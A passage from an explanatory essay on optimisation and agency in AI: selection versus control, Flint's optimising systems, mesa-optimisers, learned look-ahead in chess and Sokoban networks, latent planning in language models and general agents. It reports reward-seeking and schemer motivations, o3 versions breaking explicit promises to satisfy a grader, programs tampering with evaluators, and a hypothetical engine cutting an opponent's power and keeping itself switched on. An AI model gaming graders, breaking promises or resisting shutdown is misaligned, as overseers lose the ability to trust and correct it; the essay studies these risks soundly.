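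The bottle cap has no meaningful sensors and no way to act on what it senses. It may do its job very well, but only in one predictable way.

A thermostat adds feedback, with a rule that switches a heater according to a sensor's reading. Real thermostats store the target temperature explicitly, but Demski pointed out that a more complicated device could have many sensors and many kinds of correction, with no single part that represented the target.

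Plants achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings, yet no part of a plant appears to contain a description of those results.

A guided missile might also use a simple *world model*, an internal representation that predicts what follows from an action, to track its target. Demski supposed that the missile then calculates its turns from formulas without comparing alternative flight paths, though he wasn't sure how actual missiles work. If he was right, a missile can represent its target and a way of reaching it and still not meet the paper's definition, because it doesn't perform a search.

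The chess program adds the search, which makes it the first example to meet the paper's definition. Demski thought systems become "agent-like" before this point, but he didn't say where.

The series lists added parts and doesn't rank the systems by ability. A plant apparently lacks the missile's explicit target and world model, but it copes with far more kinds of damage. Many trees, for example, can grow a new trunk after being cut off at the base. Coping well with trouble is therefore poor evidence that a system has a world model or uses search.

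### Search inside a controller

A chess program both selects among options and steers a single course of events. Before each move, it simulates many continuations, scores the resulting positions and chooses one move. That move is final and affects the rest of the game. After the opponent replies, perhaps unexpectedly, the program searches again from the new position.

The heating optimiser could do the same by making a timetable, carrying out only the first step, measuring the room and making a new timetable. When the window has cooled the room to 14 degrees, the heater follows the new timetable and supplies 4 degrees and then 2, so the room is back at 20 by the fifth step. The total gap for the hour is 6, against 13.1 for the thermostat and 22 for the fixed timetable. Demski described search inside a controller as the best way known to build very powerful controllers.

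One can judge such a system by how good its chosen option is according to its world model, or by what actually happens. Suppose the heater is only half as strong as the model assumes. The fixed timetable leaves the room at 16 degrees and stops. The version that measures and replans brings the room to 14, 16, 18, 19 and then 19.5 degrees, because each new measurement makes up for some of the model's error. But measuring can't help if the thermometer is stuck at 20. Every ten minutes, the program will choose to supply no heat, which is the best plan according to its model, and the room will stay cold.

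Deciding what to try next in a search is also a control problem, because each candidate a program scores takes processor time that it can't get back. For the largest tours, Cook's team did part of this job by hand. People also often find good controllers through search, as when engineers train a neural network in a simulation to steer a robot.

Richard Ngo applied the distinction to people in *On Goal-Models* (2026). A high-school student who hopes to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, so she first has to select a plan. Once she is chief executive, she mostly uses control to keep the company on course. Selection therefore looks like the outer layer, with control inside it. But Ngo suggested that people get their criteria for choosing a plan from constantly adjusting their lives to maintain a picture of themselves, such as "I'm successful", which would make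 the outermost layer control again.

A commenter replied that the student was never selecting in Demski's sense, since she gets only one career. A better example of selection would be a dancer who learned six dances, performed them all for her coach and kept the coach's favourite. The commenter instead proposed a scale based on how much a system has to predict. The dancer only needs her coach's opinion to predict the judges', while the student has to predict decades of her own life. This scale seems more useful than sorting every case into two categories, and it explains why the fixed timetable failed, since the timetable relied on a prediction for the whole hour.

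### Flint's definition and the ball in the bowl

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint considered the whole physical system, including whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on, rather than looking for an optimiser. He defined an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, which he called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something disturbs it.

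The room with the thermostat passes because it approaches 20 degrees from a wide range of temperatures and recovers after someone opens and closes a window. The room with the fixed timetable fails because the timetable adds 8 degrees whatever the starting temperature. A room that starts at 12 degrees reaches 20, but one that starts at 14 would reach 22.

Flint's own examples include a computer running gradient descent. If someone changes the current estimate mid-run, the program still heads for the same answer. In the example of the depot on a straight road, one could overwrite 6.2 kilometres with 50 and the program would work its way back to 3. A satellite fails the test because a nudge puts it into a new orbit, and it doesn't tend to return to the old one. The bottle cap also fails because it keeps water in the bottle but doesn't return water that is already on the table.

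A ball in a bowl easily passes this test for optimisation. Wherever it starts, it rolls down and comes to rest at the bottom, and if someone pushes it, it rolls back. Flint, who used the example of a ball in a valley, accepted this result. He treated optimisation as a matter of degree, and the ball as a weak case because few kinds of disturbance leave the outcome unchanged. A small barrier on the slope would stop the ball, but a robot with the task of getting it to the bottom could lift it over.

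Flint also asked how easily a tiny change could give a system a different target. Altering a few memory cells might make the robot carry the ball to the highest point, but no tiny change to the ball or the valley would make the ball roll there. By this standard a thermostat is much closer to the robot than to the ball, because turning a dial changes its target from 20 to 15 degrees. His remaining measure was whether the part that optimises can be separated from the part it acts on. The robot is easy to separate from the ball it moves, but he thought a tree could not be divided this way.

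The ball shows that passing Flint's test is little evidence that a system has goals. This doesn't refute Flint, who explicitly made goal-directed agents a subset of optimising systems. *Defining optimization*, an essay on the same problem, calls cases like the ball "boring optimization", because people are usually interested in optimisation that is unusual, surprising or impressive.

A critical review posted under Flint's essay noted that mathematicians already call such a set of states an attractor, as Flint had acknowledged. The reviewer's main complaint was that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing at the start which one it is in, while the ball does so only in a bowl. Without that requirement, the reviewer argued, a list of dangers from optimisation would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming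 alongside AI, although these dangers need very different solutions.

If the open window makes the room lose 2 degrees at every step, the room settles at 16 degrees from any starting temperature and returns there after a disturbance. By Flint's definition, the target state is therefore 16 degrees, even though the dial is set to 20.

Philosophers ran into a similar problem with an older theory. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) describes how writers from the 1940s onwards tried to explain goals through two features of behaviour. A system is *plastic* if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances on the way. The problem arises when a system fails to reach its goal, as when a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. The cat's behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it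 fits the goal of catching a bird equally well.

The obvious fix is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. Tugby argues that the most obvious versions of this fix either have counterexamples or become empty. If we close the window, the room goes to 20 degrees, which is a good reason to call 20 the thermostat's goal. But someone still has to decide that the closed window is the normal case and the open one is the disturbance.

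### Different systems or different ways of looking at them

Adam Shimi, reviewing Demski's post, proposed his own distinction between *internal optimisation*, which is search inside a system, and *external optimisation*, which is the tendency that Flint described. A thermostat optimises externally without any internal search, but Shimi thought that every system with internal search was also an external optimiser.

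Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a search takes place within a world model, and if the model is wrong, the system may not optimise anything in its surroundings. The heating program with the stuck thermometer is an example. Shimi replied that the search still pushes the program's own memory towards a target state, so the computer counts as an optimising system even if the room doesn't. This answers the objection, but it also makes the search for the Korean walking tour an external optimiser, although it moved only the contents of a computer's memory towards a target.

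The commenter also noted that some optimisers don't proceed by steps. A program can place the depot by setting the slope 2(x − 3) equal to zero and solving for x, which gives 3 directly. This method has no starting guess and no path to disturb, so it is hard to see how Flint's definition would apply.

By the end of his post, Demski was unsure whether he had described two kinds of system or only two ways of analysing them. Selection mostly concerns what happens inside a system, while control concerns how well the system does in its environment, and one can analyse the same system either way. A later note, *Selection vs Control as distinguishing different types of "space of possibilities"*, illustrates this with a guided missile that searches an internal map. The missile is a controller if the possibilities are real flights, of which there is only one, and a selector if they are the routes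 on its map. The note also says that both terms stand for loose clusters of features, and recommends naming the features instead.

The thermostat supports Demski's doubt to some extent, since its rule is also a step of gradient descent. But not everything depends on the point of view, because the fixed timetable does not respond to the open window under any analysis.

One of the researchers behind the paper on learned optimisers replied to Demski, agreeing that these were two kinds of analysis. The team had concentrated on systems that search internally because such a system should still pick high-scoring options in an unfamiliar situation, whereas a controller that does not search seemed more likely to stop working. The researcher had little confidence in this argument. The researcher also conceded that the damage comes from a system's behaviour, and that the team had not managed to find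 a distinction based on behaviour alone.

Whether capable behaviour requires a world model and a search is an open question. *seven ways to improve the internal model principle* discusses a result in control theory that one of its proponents summarised by writing that a feedback regulator "must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment". The improved thermostat, which adds up past gaps, illustrates how simple such a model can be. With the window open, its extra heat settles at 2 degrees per step, exactly what the room is losing. The controller ends up storing a number that matches the heat loss without comparing any alternatives.

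## The training process and the system it produces

Training a neural network reduces its loss, the score for how wrong its outputs are. The training process does the minimising, although people often describe the network as trying to do it. Gradient descent is an optimiser that searches through possible settings of the network's *weights*, the strengths of its connections, and it returns a network much as LKH returns a tour. A tour does not search for shorter tours. Unlike a tour, though, a network can compute, and its computation might include a search of its own.

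### One training step

Suppose a tiny network estimates White's chance of winning a chess game from a single number, White's lead in pawns:

chance of winning (%) = 50 + w × lead

The network has one weight, w, which starts at 5. In the training example, White is two pawns ahead, and a strong chess program puts White's chance at 70%. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The network outputs 50 + 5 × 2 = 60.
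2. The training program calculates the loss. If it uses the squared error, the loss is (60 − 70)² = 100.
3. It calculates the gradient, the slope of the loss as w changes, which is 2 × (60 − 70) × 2 = −40. The minus sign means that a slightly larger w would lower the loss.
4. It moves w down the slope. With a step size of 0.05, the new w is 5 − 0.05 × (−40) = 7.

For the same position, the network now outputs 64, and the loss falls to 36. When training ends, an engineer can delete the examples and the code for the loss, and the network will still produce estimates, because its formula includes the number 7 but doesn't use the squared error or the target of 70.

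Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a chess network with 270 million weights in essentially this way. Training took 10 million steps of 4,096 examples each. The chess program Stockfish supplied the targets, 15.3 billion estimates of how likely a given move was to win.

In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a reward function scores the results, and the training program adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring actions more likely. This process doesn't need correct answers. The reward can stay outside the network, just as the loss does.

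### Networks that contain an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), the paper that Demski was answering, is about networks that run a search themselves. Under its definition, an optimiser must run an internal search and explicitly represent an objective, so a system can't qualify by its behaviour alone. A network that labels photographs usually doesn't qualify, however few mistakes it makes.

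When training produces a network that meets the definition, there are two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the base optimiser and the learned optimiser a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word they use as the opposite of "meta". The programmers choose the base optimiser's objective, but training selects the mesa-optimiser's, keeping whatever objective happened to produce good results on the training examples.

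Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze, an agent that searches for routes to doors earns the same full reward as one that searches for routes to red things, so the reward does not push gradient descent towards either. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent will still navigate skilfully, but to the furniture rather than the doors the programmers wanted it to reach.

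An observer who watched only the training mazes would probably conclude that both agents were trying to reach doors. Hubinger and colleagues called an objective inferred from behaviour the *behavioural objective*, and noted that even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. They expected systems that search to have more coherent objectives than a bottle cap does, but said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

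### The same moves by different methods

Two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile, and whoever takes the last stick wins. Three programs can play this game. The first looks up each pile size in a table, where the entry for 11 is "take 3". The second follows the rule "leave a multiple of four". The third tries every continuation to the end of the game and picks a move that wins against any reply. If all three take one stick whenever they can't force a win, they make the same moves in every game, but only the third is an optimiser by the 2019 definition.

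If the rules change to let players take up to four sticks, and the new option is added to the list of moves that the third program searches, that program takes one stick from 11, which is a winning move. The programs that use the table and the rule of thumb still take three, and a good opponent will beat them. No record of games played under the original rules could have revealed this difference.

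Chess has far too many positions to store in a table. Ruoss and colleagues tested their largest network on 10,000 chess puzzles, and it solved 95.4% of them, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. AlphaZero, a chess program that searches ahead, unlike the network, solved 95.6%. In fast games on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs.

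The system played without explicit search. A short piece of code used the network to score each legal move in the current position, then played the move with the highest score. The code never generated the positions that might follow later in the game, though comparing around 30 moves could be called a very shallow search.

The network also had a weakness in winning positions. The training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so the network scored a mate in three moves almost the same as a mate in five. When several winning plans had nearly equal scores, the program, which had no memory of its earlier moves, sometimes drifted between them and could end up drawing or even losing. A player whose behaviour was directed at winning would have finished the game, but the network had learned to reproduce Stockfish's estimates, which did not distinguish between the moves in these positions.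 Ruoss and colleagues fixed the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves.

The results rule out memorised positions as the explanation for most of the network's strength. They don't show whether it relied on many rules of thumb or on some kind of look-ahead between its input and output.

### Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for an answer inside Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with an external search, but the researchers switched the search off and studied the network that proposes moves. This network processes a position once, through 15 layers. At every layer it has a separate set of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares.

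"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker network doesn't, since these seemed most likely to need look-ahead. The paper numbers both players' moves in sequence, so the third move is the one the player makes after the opponent's reply.

Their main method was *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the original solution no longer worked, then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. If the probability of the correct move fell sharply, that square held information the network needed.

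The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it at a middle layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, the largest effect among the other squares was on average equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

They also found a component that passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads activations, to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy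 of the network.

The probe shows that the information is present in the network, and the patching shows that it is used. Together they are good evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, which they would call search.

Cruz (2025) studied that question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with more than one promising line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it considers both. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, but they were faint at that distance and depended heavily on the type of position.

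Even so, the network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at some earlier layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were similar to those in solved puzzles, but the late layers shifted probability from sacrifices and other forcing moves towards safe, quiet ones. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken this bias towards safe moves, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

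Sandmann and colleagues then checked whether the training process had caused the failures. Leela's network learns to match the moves that a search favours. They ran that search on the failed puzzles, and on average it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight. If these positions had come up in training, the loss would have pushed the network towards the correct move. They probably never did, and a preference that works in ordinary games carried over to positions where it fails. So a network can contain a working look-ahead procedure and still act on a preference that conflicts with both the procedure and the training objective.

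### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no planning routine or explicit world model built in. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

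Researchers trained probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Before the agent had moved, these predictions formed a map of arrows that usually connected boxes to targets. The arrows extended forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agent sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one, and its plans improved when the researchers made it stand still for the first five steps.

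To test whether the agent followed these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then edited its activations along the directions the probes had learned, removing the short route from the plan and adding the start of the long one. For comparison, they made edits of similar size along directions from untrained probes.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Comparison | Agent pushes the box the long way | Comparison |
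|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The comparison figures varied a lot between random probes, so the gap is less certain for the weakest result, which came from pushing the box after an edit to layer 1. The effect is clear for the walking levels and for the third layer.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network makes plans. The network has 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, and 59 of them hold pieces of planned paths. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Fixed patterns of weights extend a path one square at a time. The numbers turn negative at a wall, and these negative values spread back along the path and erase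 it, so another path can replace it. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the agent's success rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, after which an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

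Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that they had found a learned optimiser and its learned objective. That objective differs from the training reward, which deducts 0.1 for every step. The path channels don't encode path length. The agent tends to take short routes because a short path usually connects the box to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but the red-door example describes the same kind of gap between reward and learned objective.

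The evidence for search is strong, but it is more debatable whether numbers spreading across a grid amount to an objective that the network explicitly represents, as the 2019 definition requires. The plans consist of steps and pushes on the current board, and neither study found an aim that extends beyond the current level.

### Planning a word ahead

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some can plan in writing before they answer, but it is harder to find out whether they also plan without writing anything down. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for such hidden planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must shape the words that lead up to it.

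To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". Among the Qwen-3 models the researchers tested, the two smallest always chose "a", and only those with at least 14 billion weights reliably got "an" right. When the researchers switched off the internal features that represented the planned word, the models did worse on the "an" cases. Multiplying the same features by five made models that had failed do better. The researchers found similar features when a model had to choose between "is" and "are" before giving the answer to a subtraction. The "an" results could be explained without planning if the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, but that explanation is much less plausible for the subtraction case.

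The Qwen models planned little when completing rhyming couplets. They often identified a rhyme in advance but rarely built the line towards it. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did both. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line that led up to the word.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can find information in a model that the model doesn't use. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, just before the model starts the second line of a couplet. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. The change had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept taking the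 rhyme from the last word of the first line.

Hidden planning became more common with size among the Qwen models, so larger models may do more of it than these experiments found. The plans covered a few words at most.

### Which motivations training selects for

Companies also train language models by reinforcement learning, often with an automatic grader that scores the models' work. This raises the red-door problem again. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader will reward.

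The *behavioural selection model* is a way to think about which of these training produces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from an AI safety research group, applies it. A motivation influences what a model does in training, training reinforces some of those actions, and this determines how much influence the motivation has once people use the model. The model describes three families of motivation that do about as well as possible under this selection:

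- *Fitness-seekers* aim at doing well in the selection itself, or at something close to it such as reward.
- *Schemers* have a long-term goal and seek reward because it helps them keep the influence they need to achieve it.
- *Optimal kludges* are patchworks of narrower drives and habits that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

All three score about equally well in training, so the score doesn't determine which one training produces. Redwood Research gives one reason to expect fitness-seekers more than schemers. A schemer must also reason that it should seek reward only as long as this serves its long-term goal. If seeking reward always serves that goal during training, the model never uses the part that handles exceptions. Training may then remove that part, which would leave a fitness-seeker. This is plausible, but it depends on how strongly training removes parts that don't affect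 the score. The argument also does little to rule out a model that wants reward over a longer period than the current task, because its reasoning hardly differs from that of a model that wants reward only on the current task. Redwood Research itself calls it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to distinguish the motivations. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other, the preferences are reversed. They instilled these beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise the same information in a prompt as a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by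 breaking an explicit promise.

They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a run of reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewards | Finishing the task | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

The later version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average tendency to side with the grader on programming style also rose during the run, while choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied by task.

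A network need not represent the process that trained it, but some apparently come to do so. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. The later o3 version fits this description well on the promise task, since it changed its actions when its beliefs about the grader changed. This comes closer to evidence of a goal than the discovery of a plan for one Sokoban level does. But the experiment measured the model's behaviour on the immediate task, which would look the same whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or used it to protect a longer-term aim.

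## What turns an optimiser into an agent with open-ended goals

Stockfish, the chess program that supplied the training targets for Ruoss and colleagues' network, hardly ever gives up its queen without getting something in return. It also never cuts the power to its opponent's computer, although the opponent would then lose on time. Both behaviours arise because the engine chooses only among legal moves, using a world model that contains only the board. Its search avoids losing the queen because that leads to positions with low scores, while cutting the power is not among its options.

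An open-ended goal concerns the world at large and has no fixed list of permitted moves or built-in stopping point. Stockfish doesn't have such a goal, and it lacks several parts it would need to pursue one.

### How a chess engine could come to pull the plug

Suppose a programmer connects the engine to a remote-controlled socket that powers the opponent's computer, and adds "switch off the socket" to the list of moves. The engine can now affect the world outside the game, but its model has no rule for what the socket does. The search would treat the new move as a pass, which leaves the board unchanged and gives the opponent a free turn. The engine would choose it only in the rare positions where every real move would weaken its own position.

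Next, the programmer extends the world model. Under the new rules, the opponent stops moving once the socket is off, so its clock runs out and the game counts as a win. The same search that protected the queen will now switch off the socket on the first move of every game. It does so because the engine has one more action and a model that connects this action to the score, not because the engine has become hostile. The objective function matters too, since an engine that scored only checkmates would leave the socket on and keep playing.

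In chess, keeping the queen is a sub-goal, something worth achieving because it helps achieve something else. Programmers have often written a high value for the queen into the scoring formula. But an engine that scored only wins and losses, and could search to the end of the game, would still keep its queen in most positions, because players who lose it for nothing usually lose the game. If the engine's model also covered the world beyond the board, the same process would produce sub-goals that have little to do with chess. The engine can't win if its computer loses power, so a search that looked far enough ahead would favour plans that kept the computer switched on.

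If the socket were in a locked room, the engine would have to find out who had the key and carry out a plan over hours or days. A chess position contains nearly everything a player needs to choose the next move, so an engine can start afresh each turn. A longer plan requires the system to keep a record of what it has tried and what remains to be done, and to look for information. The blog Astral Codex Ten grants that a chess engine has goals and sub-goals, such as capturing the opposing queen, but doesn't count it as an agent, because the engine doesn't try to learn new facts about the world.

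Even with these additions, the engine could pursue only one aim. Someone would have to rewrite its scoring code to make it play for a draw or lose on purpose. A general agent takes the goal as an input, along with the situation, so its user can replace "win this game" with "book a flight" without rebuilding the agent.

A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, made a similar point about why chess programs behave as their makers want. Programmers can describe every possible chess move, so they can restrict the program's search to those moves. A person who had to win at chess without that restriction would get a copy of the chess engine Stockfish instead of studying the game.

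### The world-model theorem

The programmer in this example wrote the world model by hand. Nobody does that for a network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and researchers have long disagreed about whether such a network needs a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from acting and sensing alone. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, sufficiently general agents must have a world model.

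They use "world model" to mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances of each possible next state given the current state and action. Other researchers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the systems called world models.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where every state can be reached from every other and the transition probabilities stay the same over time. The agent sees the full state and is a deterministic policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*, n.

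The agent can do worse than the best possible agent, but its failure rate, δ, limits how much worse. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The same δ applies to every goal up to depth n.

The proof uses the agent's choices as measurements. Suppose a delivery robot often meets a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes, and an experimenter wants to find this figure by watching the robot. The experimenter offers it a choice between two goals:

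- Step left first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most r times.
- Step right first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than r times.

The robot can't influence the door, so its best choice is the more likely outcome. When r is 6, "more than six" happens 65% of the time, so a perfect agent steps right. When r is 7, "at most seven" happens 62% of the time, so it steps left. The experimenter can infer from the switch at 7 that the door opens on between 65% and 74% of pushes. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the switch comes at 70, and the range narrows to between 69.4% and 70.4%. The experimenter can repeat this for every state and action to recover all the transition probabilities without looking inside the robot.

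An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. Richens and colleagues proved that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. For the sticky door, with P = 0.7, this gives the following limits:

| Depth of goals | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
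| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Greater depth makes up for a lower success rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 1,001 sub-goals must encode the door as accurately as the formula requires of a perfect agent on goals with 101. The formula is much weaker for rare events. If something happens once in 10,000 tries, the formula allows a perfect agent at depth 101 an error of up to 0.0014, which is 14 times the true probability. A very capable agent could therefore know almost nothing about such an event.

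The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues call an agent *myopic* if it handles only goals that its first action has to achieve immediately. To open the door on the next step, the robot only has to rank pushing above waiting. It will push whether the door opens on 70% of pushes or on 20%, so nobody can infer the true rate from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of such probabilities from an optimal myopic agent. A thermostat can work with little information about its environment for much the same reason, since it only ever corrects the current temperature.

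They also tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered model was still low. It fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that act partly at random. For the latter, the proof requires δ below one half, and the estimates are less accurate.

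The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. It guarantees that somebody could reconstruct a model from the agent's choices, but Richens and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the agent uses one to plan. An impossibly large table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem's conditions, without any planning. The model also need only cover the environment in which the agent is competent. An engine that could achieve any goal on a chessboard would have to contain a model of chess, but not of anything outside the game, such as power cables.

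The theorem also assumes the goal is known. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues' method infers the model from the policy and the goal, so it can't help an observer who doesn't know the goal.

### Where the goal sits in current systems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, puts a language model inside an evolutionary algorithm. Its users have applied it to pure mathematics and to practical programming. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), for example, is about speeding up calculations on encrypted data. A person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. The system then repeats four steps:

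1. It picks programs from its database and combines them with a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The system compiles the new programs and runs the evaluator on them.
4. It adds the best of the correct ones to the database.

The system also keeps the population varied, for instance by evolving separate groups of programs on different "islands", so that one early success doesn't crowd out the other programs.

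The language model replaces the random mutation used in older evolutionary algorithms, and it works better because most random changes to a program break the program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the model the generator and the evaluator the "fitness function". The results it cites include new limits on how well fast algorithms can approximate the shortest tour in the travelling salesman problem.

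The goal is mainly in the evaluator, with a description in the prompt, and can be changed without retraining the model. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to look for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without forming certain patterns. In AlphaEvolve itself, the model's weights don't change during a search, so the database has to serve as the memory.

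People still do much of the work of setting the goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's users usually began with a clear mathematical objective, such as fitting as many spheres as possible around another of the same size, but often didn't know how best to define the problem for the system. In ordinary research, too, such details often emerge only after the first results, so the software's designers built an interface that lets users revise experiments as they go.

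An evolutionary loop has no test for whether a program is the best possible, so something outside the loop has to end the search, usually a budget or a person's decision. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source successor, compares systems that have the same budget. In CodeEvolve, a language model can also rewrite the prompts that guide the search, so the search method changes along with the programs, while the evaluator stays fixed.

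AlphaEvolve's search space is far wider than a list of chess moves, because it includes any program the language model can write. That could include a program that tampers with the evaluator to get a high score. AlphaEvolve's users therefore have to run its programs where they can't do damage, a precaution that a chess engine doesn't require.

*Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) describes how language models that work with tools progressed from answering questions to serving as assistants and then as general-purpose agents. An ordinary program, often called a scaffold, runs such a model in a loop. It sends the model the user's request, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes some reasoning and then a request to use a tool, such as to search the web or run a command. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the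 model again. Notes and files can preserve information after the record becomes too long or the session ends. The loop stops when the model writes a final answer, the loop reaches a time or spending limit, or a person intervenes.

| | Search | Goal | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Over legal moves | In the scoring code | A time limit for each move; the end of the game |
| AlphaEvolve | Over programs that the language model proposes | In the user's evaluator and instructions | A budget or the user's decision |
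| Language model with tools | In the model's reasoning and in trial and error with the tools | In the user's request, as the model interprets it, and in whatever motivations training produced | The model's judgement that it has finished, within limits in the scaffold |

In the last row, every column depends partly on the model's own judgement. If somebody gives such a system a command line and asks it to beat a chess engine, its candidates are all the commands it can type. It has learned about computers as well as chess, so its options include switching off the engine.

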